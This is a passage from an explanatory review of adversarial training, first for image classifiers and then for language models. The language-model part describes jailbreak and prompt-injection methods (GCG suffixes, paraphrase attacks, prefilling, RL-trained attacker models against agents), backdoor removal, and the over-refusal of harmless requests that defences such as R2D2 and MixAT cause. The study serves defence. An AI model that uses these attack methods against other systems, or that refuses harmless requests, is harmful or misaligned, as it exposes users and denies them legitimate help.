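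In one artificial task, feature x₁ is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the correct label. Feature x₂ is +1 or −1 and matches the label 99% of the time in the collected data, but only about half the time elsewhere. At a training radius of 0.9, the attacker can flip the sign of x₁ but not of x₂, so a network that uses only x₂ has a robust accuracy of 99% on the collected data. However, this network gives the same answer even when an attacker changes the correct label by flipping the sign of x₁.

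Varying the features that should not matter can help. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted MNIST digits before adding PGD noise, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often. But at large training radii, they still did worse than an undefended network.

### Why no single radius fits every image

The smallest change that alters the correct label differs from image to image, and Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to convert than others. Suppose the smallest such change is 0.2 for one digit and 0.5 for another. Training with a perturbation limit of 0.3 trains the network to ignore a change that alters the first digit's correct label, but omits harmless changes to the second digit that are larger than 0.3.

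Even a radius chosen for a single image can fail, because harmless and meaningful changes to that image can be the same size, as with the rose hip photograph. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and the change had an L2 size of 19, the same as imperceptible random noise. A network that is robust to every change of this size must give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch image. A smaller radius that excludes the pineapple also excludes the harmless noise.

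The ideal distance would always place images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing it is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program could use it to label any new image by finding the nearest of a set of stored examples, one for each class. Perceptual distances are therefore only a partial remedy.

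Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) report in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that doubling the PGD training radius to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.12% to 64.93%, but raised accuracy under a strong gradient attack at 16/255 from 15.77% to 26.73%. They attribute the drop in accuracy on unaltered images to training on perturbed images such as a frog altered to look partly like a deer but still labeled "frog". This may not explain the whole drop, since Hou and Liu found that accuracy on unaltered images fell even with training at 1/255, where a perturbation is very unlikely to change an image's correct label.

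### Attacks that remove class information

Adversarial training can also reduce robust accuracy when every change in the perturbation set preserves the correct label. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) studies "directed attacks", such as a sticker on a stop sign or motion blur on a flying bird, which hide some of the information that identifies the object.

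Their theory uses a linear classifier and inputs with one useful feature, equal to r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. All the other features are random noise. The attacker can move the useful feature by up to ε, which is less than r/2, so a classifier that uses only its sign is always right. Adversarial training moves each example towards the boundary, and the trained classifier weights the useful feature and the noise in the ratio

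(r − 2ε) : 2γ

where γ measures how well the noise alone happens to separate the training examples. With r = 12 and ε = 4.5, the first number falls from 12 to 3, so the useful feature gets a quarter of its former relative weight. Clarysse and colleagues proved that when there are fewer examples than noise features, robust error always rises with the training radius.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. The attacker could blur the bird or change its brightness. With 20 training images, adversarial training made networks slightly less likely to change their answer under attack, but it raised their ordinary error by more, so robust error increased. For motion blur, adversarial training already helped with 50 images. In the paper's 2022 version, they report that for brightness changes, adversarial training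 hurt with fewer than 200 images.

A weak search did not cause this failure, since the tests covered every blur level and a fine grid of brightness levels, and stronger attacks during training made the results worse. The failure was also specific to directed attacks, as L∞ and L2 training improved robustness even with few images. More data of the same kind solves this problem, but it might never reveal the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found.

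### How often people misread benchmark attacks

The standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is meant to be small enough to preserve every label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this with a network that was 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

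By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the whole test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. If they would also have been right about the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar limit by fitting a formula to the results of many training runs:

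loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. With unlimited amounts of both, and perfect synthetic training data, only E remains. They estimated E at 0.48, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy under their conversion from loss. They also estimated that reaching human performance by scaling current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations.

The two figures agree less closely than they appear to. A second version of the formula gives an E of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into 87%, and both versions extrapolate far beyond any network that exists. The three people were all members of the research team. They also misread at least a tenth of the same images before the attack, so the perturbations did not cause all of their errors. The 90% figure does not measure human robustness either, because the attack targeted the network, and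 an attack aimed at people might fool them more often.

The study suggests that a perfect benchmark score is the wrong goal, because a network scoring 100% would have to give the original label to images in which people see something else. But most of the network's errors were real mistakes, since 1,902 of the 2,629 were on valid images. Removing the invalid images raised the network's score only to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

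Later evidence on the 8/255 limit is thin. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that was shown two attacked images with a short list of classes and chose the attacker's class for both. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people noticed the changes in over 80% of images altered by 8/255, but this does not show that they misread the images.

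Theory also limits robust accuracy to below 100%. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that the lowest possible robust error is greater than the Bayes error, which is the error that even the best classifier makes because classes overlap. This limit depends on the data and the perturbation radius, so better training cannot remove it.

### Robust networks and human judgement

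Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared people with robust ImageNet networks on images designed to make the networks disagree. They used a gradient-free search to adjust an image generator's inputs until two networks confidently chose different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for such images, 1,008 in total.

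The four networks used to make the images agreed with people on 48.6–51.3% of choices. The design forces the average to be about 50%, because a person's choice always matches exactly one of the two competing networks. We can therefore conclude only that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others.

Seventeen other robust networks provide better evidence. Their agreement with people was 67.3%, compared with 81.3% among people. All the networks were adversarially robust, so the comparison does not show whether adversarial training widened or narrowed the gap.

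### Fitting the training to each image

One remedy is to give each training image its own radius. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed this in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), after finding that 8/255 was too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. They report a better trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness than with standard adversarial training. Individual radii don't solve the goldfinch problem, though, because a ball of any size includes or excludes changes by their norm alone.

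Addepalli and colleagues instead vary what the network has to learn from each perturbation. For radii up to 12/255, they train much as usual. Beyond that, they alternate between two kinds of perturbation:

- **Changes that should preserve the label.** The attack includes a penalty on perceptual distance, and the network learns to keep its original prediction.
- **Changes that may alter the label.** The attack has no such penalty, and the network learns to give a blend of its predictions for the original image and for a more strongly perturbed copy.

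The method's reported results are better than those of standard PGD training at both 8/255 and 16/255. However, the method uses the network's own prediction in place of human judgement, so it can reinforce the network's mistakes about class boundaries.

Other researchers have changed the definition of robustness. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) distinguishes a loss that counts only label-preserving changes from one that also requires the model to predict the new label when a change alters it. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a loss that adapts to the distance between classes in the data, but tests it only on synthetic data and standard UCI datasets. For directed attacks, Clarysse and colleagues suspect that giving each example its own perturbation radius may not help either, because these attacks weaken all the features that identify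 the object, but they have not tested this.

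## Gradient-based adversarial training for language models

The size of a change is an even poorer guide to its effect on meaning in text than in images. Inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. Language models also read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker editing text can't shift a token slightly the way they could shift a pixel's colour value.

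Most of the research concerns chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. In a jailbreak, the user rewords or adds to such a request so that the model complies. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for its user. Both are adversarial examples, because the correct response stays the same while the input changes.

### Why a gradient step lands between words

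A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. An attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, just as with pixels. But only a few points in the embedding space correspond to tokens. If "cat" is at (1, 0) and "dog" is at (0, 1), PGD might move "cat" to (0.95, 0.05), which can't be typed because it doesn't correspond to any token.

An attacker limited to real text has to search through combinations of tokens. One common attack appends a suffix to the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on the candidates and keeps the best. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries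 each, which comes to 256,000 queries for one suffix.

The training loss also has to change, because a chatbot has no single correct label. The training data pairs each harmful request with a harmful answer and a safe one, usually a refusal. The attacker searches for a perturbation that makes the harmful answer more likely, and the weight update then lowers a loss with three parts:

- The "toward" loss falls as the safe answer to the attacked prompt becomes more likely.
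- The "away" loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely.
- The utility loss is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. Without it, the model may learn to refuse everything.

### Searching over tokens during training

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used this loss in R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), which trains on GCG suffixes. One GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100 GPU, too long to repeat for every training prompt. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 prompts with attack suffixes. Each training step draws eight of them, improves their suffixes with five GCG steps against the current weights, and updates the weights. Every 50 training steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

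GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that general robustness may require training against several different attacks.

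### Perturbing the embeddings

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAT, which attacks token embeddings without requiring the result to be text. The attack takes ten signed gradient steps and keeps each token's embedding within an L2 ball around its original position. The ball's radius is 5–10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Unrelated directions in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, and two embeddings of average length at right angles are 14 to 28 times this radius apart. If token embeddings are spaced this way, the ball around a token would contain no other token, so CAT would train almost entirely on inputs that no user could enter.

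CAT's advantage is speed. Its search takes ten forward and ten backward passes per prompt, while five GCG steps take 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes for a full R2D2 training run and 234,000 for a CAT run.

CAT's away loss is ln p, where p is the probability of the harmful answer. Cutting p from 0.5 to 0.005 lowers the loss by 4.6, and cutting p by another factor of 100 lowers the loss by 4.6 again, although the harmful answer is already unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs to stop training from lowering the loss this way. R2D2's version, −ln(1 − p), levels off at zero without a cut-off, but it gave a much worse balance between robustness and usefulness in their tests.

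A second method, CAPO, uses the loss

(h − 1/(2β))²

where h measures how far the model now favours the safe answer over the harmful one under attack, in log probability, relative to the original model without an attack. If β is 0.25, the target for h is 2. Overshooting the target raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything, so CAPO needs no utility data.

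Robustness to these untypable inputs carried over to text. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to a Zephyr-7B model trained with CAT, compared with 40% for the R2D2 version. A Phi-3-mini model trained with CAPO resisted GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, an attack that evolves jailbreak prompts, on all 40 test requests, though this is still consistent with a true success rate of about 7%. However, PAIR remained effective against CAT-trained Phi-3 and Mistral models. The perturbations were essential, since a Gemma model gained no robustness when Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO without them.

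They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and propose embedding attacks as a substitute that needs less compute. The p-value of 0.0075 is what a comparison of four models would give, so the evidence is weak. Training with one attack step instead of ten gave similar robustness, but CAPO runs last only 360 updates, so this does not rule out catastrophic overfitting in longer training.

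The transfer has a partial theoretical explanation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model with an embedding layer, in which the training attack moves embeddings and the test attack changes the end of the prompt. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental evidence that the length of attack a model can resist grows with the square of the length of the suffixes used in training. Neither result concerns paraphrases, which can change the whole prompt.

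### Perturbing the activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used latent adversarial training (LAT), in which PGD perturbs the residual stream, the activations that each layer reads and adds to. They attacked four evenly spaced layers at once, each within its own L2 ball, and only at the prompt positions. The attacker minimises the training loss with the safe and harmful answers swapped.

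They reason that later layers represent more abstract features, so a small change there may correspond to a change of wording that no small change to the embeddings could produce. LAT could also help with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. A search over activations can produce the behaviour without the trigger, which a search over inputs would have to find. Sheshadri and colleagues report that LAT helped remove backdoors when the trigger was unknown.

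The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. "Refusal training" uses the toward and away losses without perturbations, and the method in the last column adds both embedding and activation attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer.

| Attack success rate | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
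| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement against prefilling and GCG, but it made PAIR more effective, and adding the perturbations reversed this. The final model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand. Their automatic grader may have exaggerated the attacks' success rates, since they estimate that in some cases most of the recorded successes were false alarms.

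### Mixing paraphrases with gradient attacks

*MixAT* (2025) combines discrete and continuous perturbations. The method first rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies from an attack called PAP, then runs the embedding attack on the rewritten version. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of a request x, the perturbation set is

R(x) + L2 ball of radius ε

Half the training batches use paraphrases and half use the original requests. A variant called DualAT trains on both paraphrases and embedding attacks but never combines them. This is like attacking an image with either noise or a rotation, rather than both at once.

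The table gives the paper's results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of six attacks, or asking directly, produced a harmful answer. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered, out of 250 from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal.

| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
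|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| LAT | 45.0% | 62.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 10.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

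Training on one kind of perturbation left models with large gaps in robustness to other kinds, as it did with image norms. R2D2 stopped GCG suffixes completely but not paraphrases, while training on paraphrases stopped paraphrases but not GCG. CAT blocked most suffixes, but paraphrases still worked on two in five requests. MixAT closed most of both gaps with about $11 of compute, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training mix further lowered the worst-case attack success rate but multiplied the cost by eight.

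The attacks also have to adapt to the model during training. When the MixAT team generated them all in advance on the original model, the worst-case success rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. (The first figure differs from the 15% in the table by a single request.)

Some of these comparisons are unreliable. Xhonneux and colleagues found PAIR four times as effective against R2D2 as against CAT, but in the MixAT tests it was almost six times as effective against CAT as against R2D2. Sampling error on 40 requests is unlikely to reverse a gap that large, so the two teams probably ran PAIR or the models differently. The LAT results for Llama 3 also vary. The model that Sheshadri and colleagues released had a worst-case attack success rate of 40%, but the one that the MixAT team trained with the public LAT code had a rate of 67.5%.

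All these methods also start from a limited list of harmful requests. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that this is why trained models still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. It proposes drawing training prompts from a generative model instead of a fixed dataset. The limited list is a separate problem from the search, since even a perfect search around each training request might never reach a request of another kind.

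### The cost in refused harmless requests

A model can resist every attack by refusing to answer anything, so attack success rates mean little without a test on harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The training data consisted mostly of direct commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse requests because of their grammar. The models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained showed some of the same behaviour, and polite wording also led them to answer harmful requests.

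R2D2 could score well on general knowledge and still refuse most questions in an actual chat, because standard benchmarks often omit the chat template, the markers that frame a conversation. In the MixAT tests, it answered 30% of 40 simple harmless questions, compared with 97.5% for both CAT and MixAT.

XSTest is harder, and models trained with MixAT answer fewer of its harmless requests than MixAT's overall scores suggest. On Llama 3, the MixAT model had a worst-case attack success rate of 25% but answered only 40% of the harmless requests, down from 98% before training. The released LAT model had a higher worst-case rate, 40%, but answered 63.6% of the harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, MixAT cut the worst-case rate from 100% to 7.5%, but it also cut the share of harmless requests answered from 98.8% to 47.2%. A developer of a general-purpose assistant might reasonably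 reject that trade-off.

### When overconfidence looks like robustness

Text models can also appear robust because an attack has lost the signal it relies on, as happens with image models under gradient masking. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) studies this in text classifiers. A classifier is miscalibrated if its confidence doesn't match how often it is right.

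Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 100 can leave PGD with no cross-entropy gradient on images, and it also hinders attacks on text. When an attacker replaces a word in a film review, the probabilities change so little that the attacker cannot tell whether the replacement helped. This also misleads gradient-free attacks that rely on probabilities.

Some adversarial training produces this effect by accident. Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), the corrected weight update from Latorre et al., made text classifiers almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction. Raina et al. traced this overconfidence to a step that rescales the gradients to a fixed length. Adding the same step to ordinary PGD training also made classifiers overconfident. The table shows accuracy on film reviews under TextFooler, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters.

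| Model | TextFooler | TextFooler, calibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | – | 20.1% | – |
| Ordinary, made overconfident | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| DDi | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD with rescaled gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |

For the calibrated columns, the attacker divides the model's scores by a constant that makes its confidence realistic on ordinary examples, searches for adversarial examples on this rescaled model, and then uses them on the original. Almost all the apparent robustness disappears. The second row shows this most clearly, because the overconfident model makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary one and so cannot be any more robust.

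Ordinary PGD training on embeddings, without the rescaling, raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 17.8% to 19.9%. Robustness in embedding space carried over to text attacks much less in these classifiers than in Xhonneux and colleagues' chatbots. Training with all scores divided by 200, which forces the network to separate the classes more widely, raised an ordinary model's accuracy under DeepWordBug from 21.1% to 35.2% after calibration. Raina and colleagues did not test chatbots, so it is unknown how much miscalibration affects the results for CAT, LAT or MixAT.

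### What stronger tests found in 2025

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They adapted their attacks to each defence and did not limit computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although attack success rates in most of the original evaluations were near zero.

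Three of the defences trained models on adversarial data. One of these, Meta SecAlign, had an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of prompt injections and 96% under an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image models trained on precomputed attacks, and argue that only attacks optimised within the training loop have produced meaningful robustness. They did not test CAT, LAT or MixAT, so their results don't show how robust those methods are, but they do suggest that testing them only on fixed attacks could overstate their robustness.

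They still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, and they generally recommend searching over text directly. One gradient attack did succeed 96% of the time against one defence, but a failed gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness.

People were more dependable. More than 500 took part in an online competition and together broke every defence in it. They succeeded in all of a selected subset of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people somewhat, since it pools the best efforts of a large group. Still, the competitors had only limited information about the systems, so their success means that the automated search missed many attacks.

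### Training against other language models

Developers have since begun to automate what the human attackers did. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in OpenAI's Atlas web browser. A successful attack might make the agent send an email or transfer money after dozens of steps. This outcome does not vary smoothly with the words of the attack, but reinforcement learning needs only a score at the end. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator returns the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacker revises its attempt several times before submitting it. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks this model found and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025.

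Gradients are still used, but they update the attacker's weights instead of the prompt. The attacker therefore doesn't need the defender's gradient, and masking that gradient doesn't protect the defender. Training the attacker once also spreads the computation for the search over many prompts.

Many of these attackers learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *CHASE* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter attacker makes eight attempts per prompt. If two succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, and training makes the two successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail with the same score, the attacker learns nothing from that prompt. A defender that blocks every attempt can therefore stop the attacker from improving, even if other attacks would still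 succeed.

Graded scores reduce this problem. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) scores how far each answer fulfils the attacker's goal and trains the attacker and the defender in turn. The defender receives a separate reward for its answers to harmless requests, which serves the same purpose as CAT's utility loss.

An attacker can also become repetitive. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that an attacker trained alone settled on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, regardless of the request it started from. When one model played both attacker and defender and learned from both roles, the attacks stayed more varied.

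OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) describes the largest published use of this approach. GPT-Red is an attacker trained alongside a varied group of defender models. It earns a reward for causing a failure, while the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Wallace reports that the training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, more than any previously documented safety training. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and kept the attacker private.

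GPT-Red was tested on scenarios absent from its training. It succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. In 2025, people had done better than machines, although the tasks and participants were different. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also compromised a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the new model, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI reports that its general capabilities were unaffected and that it did not refuse legitimate requests more often. The scenarios were new, but the attacker was the one GPT-5.6 had trained against, so the figure has the same weakness as a PGD test of a PGD-trained network. An attacker could also succeed by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent and each had GPT-Red's success rate, the chance of at least one success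 in 1,000 tries would be 39%.
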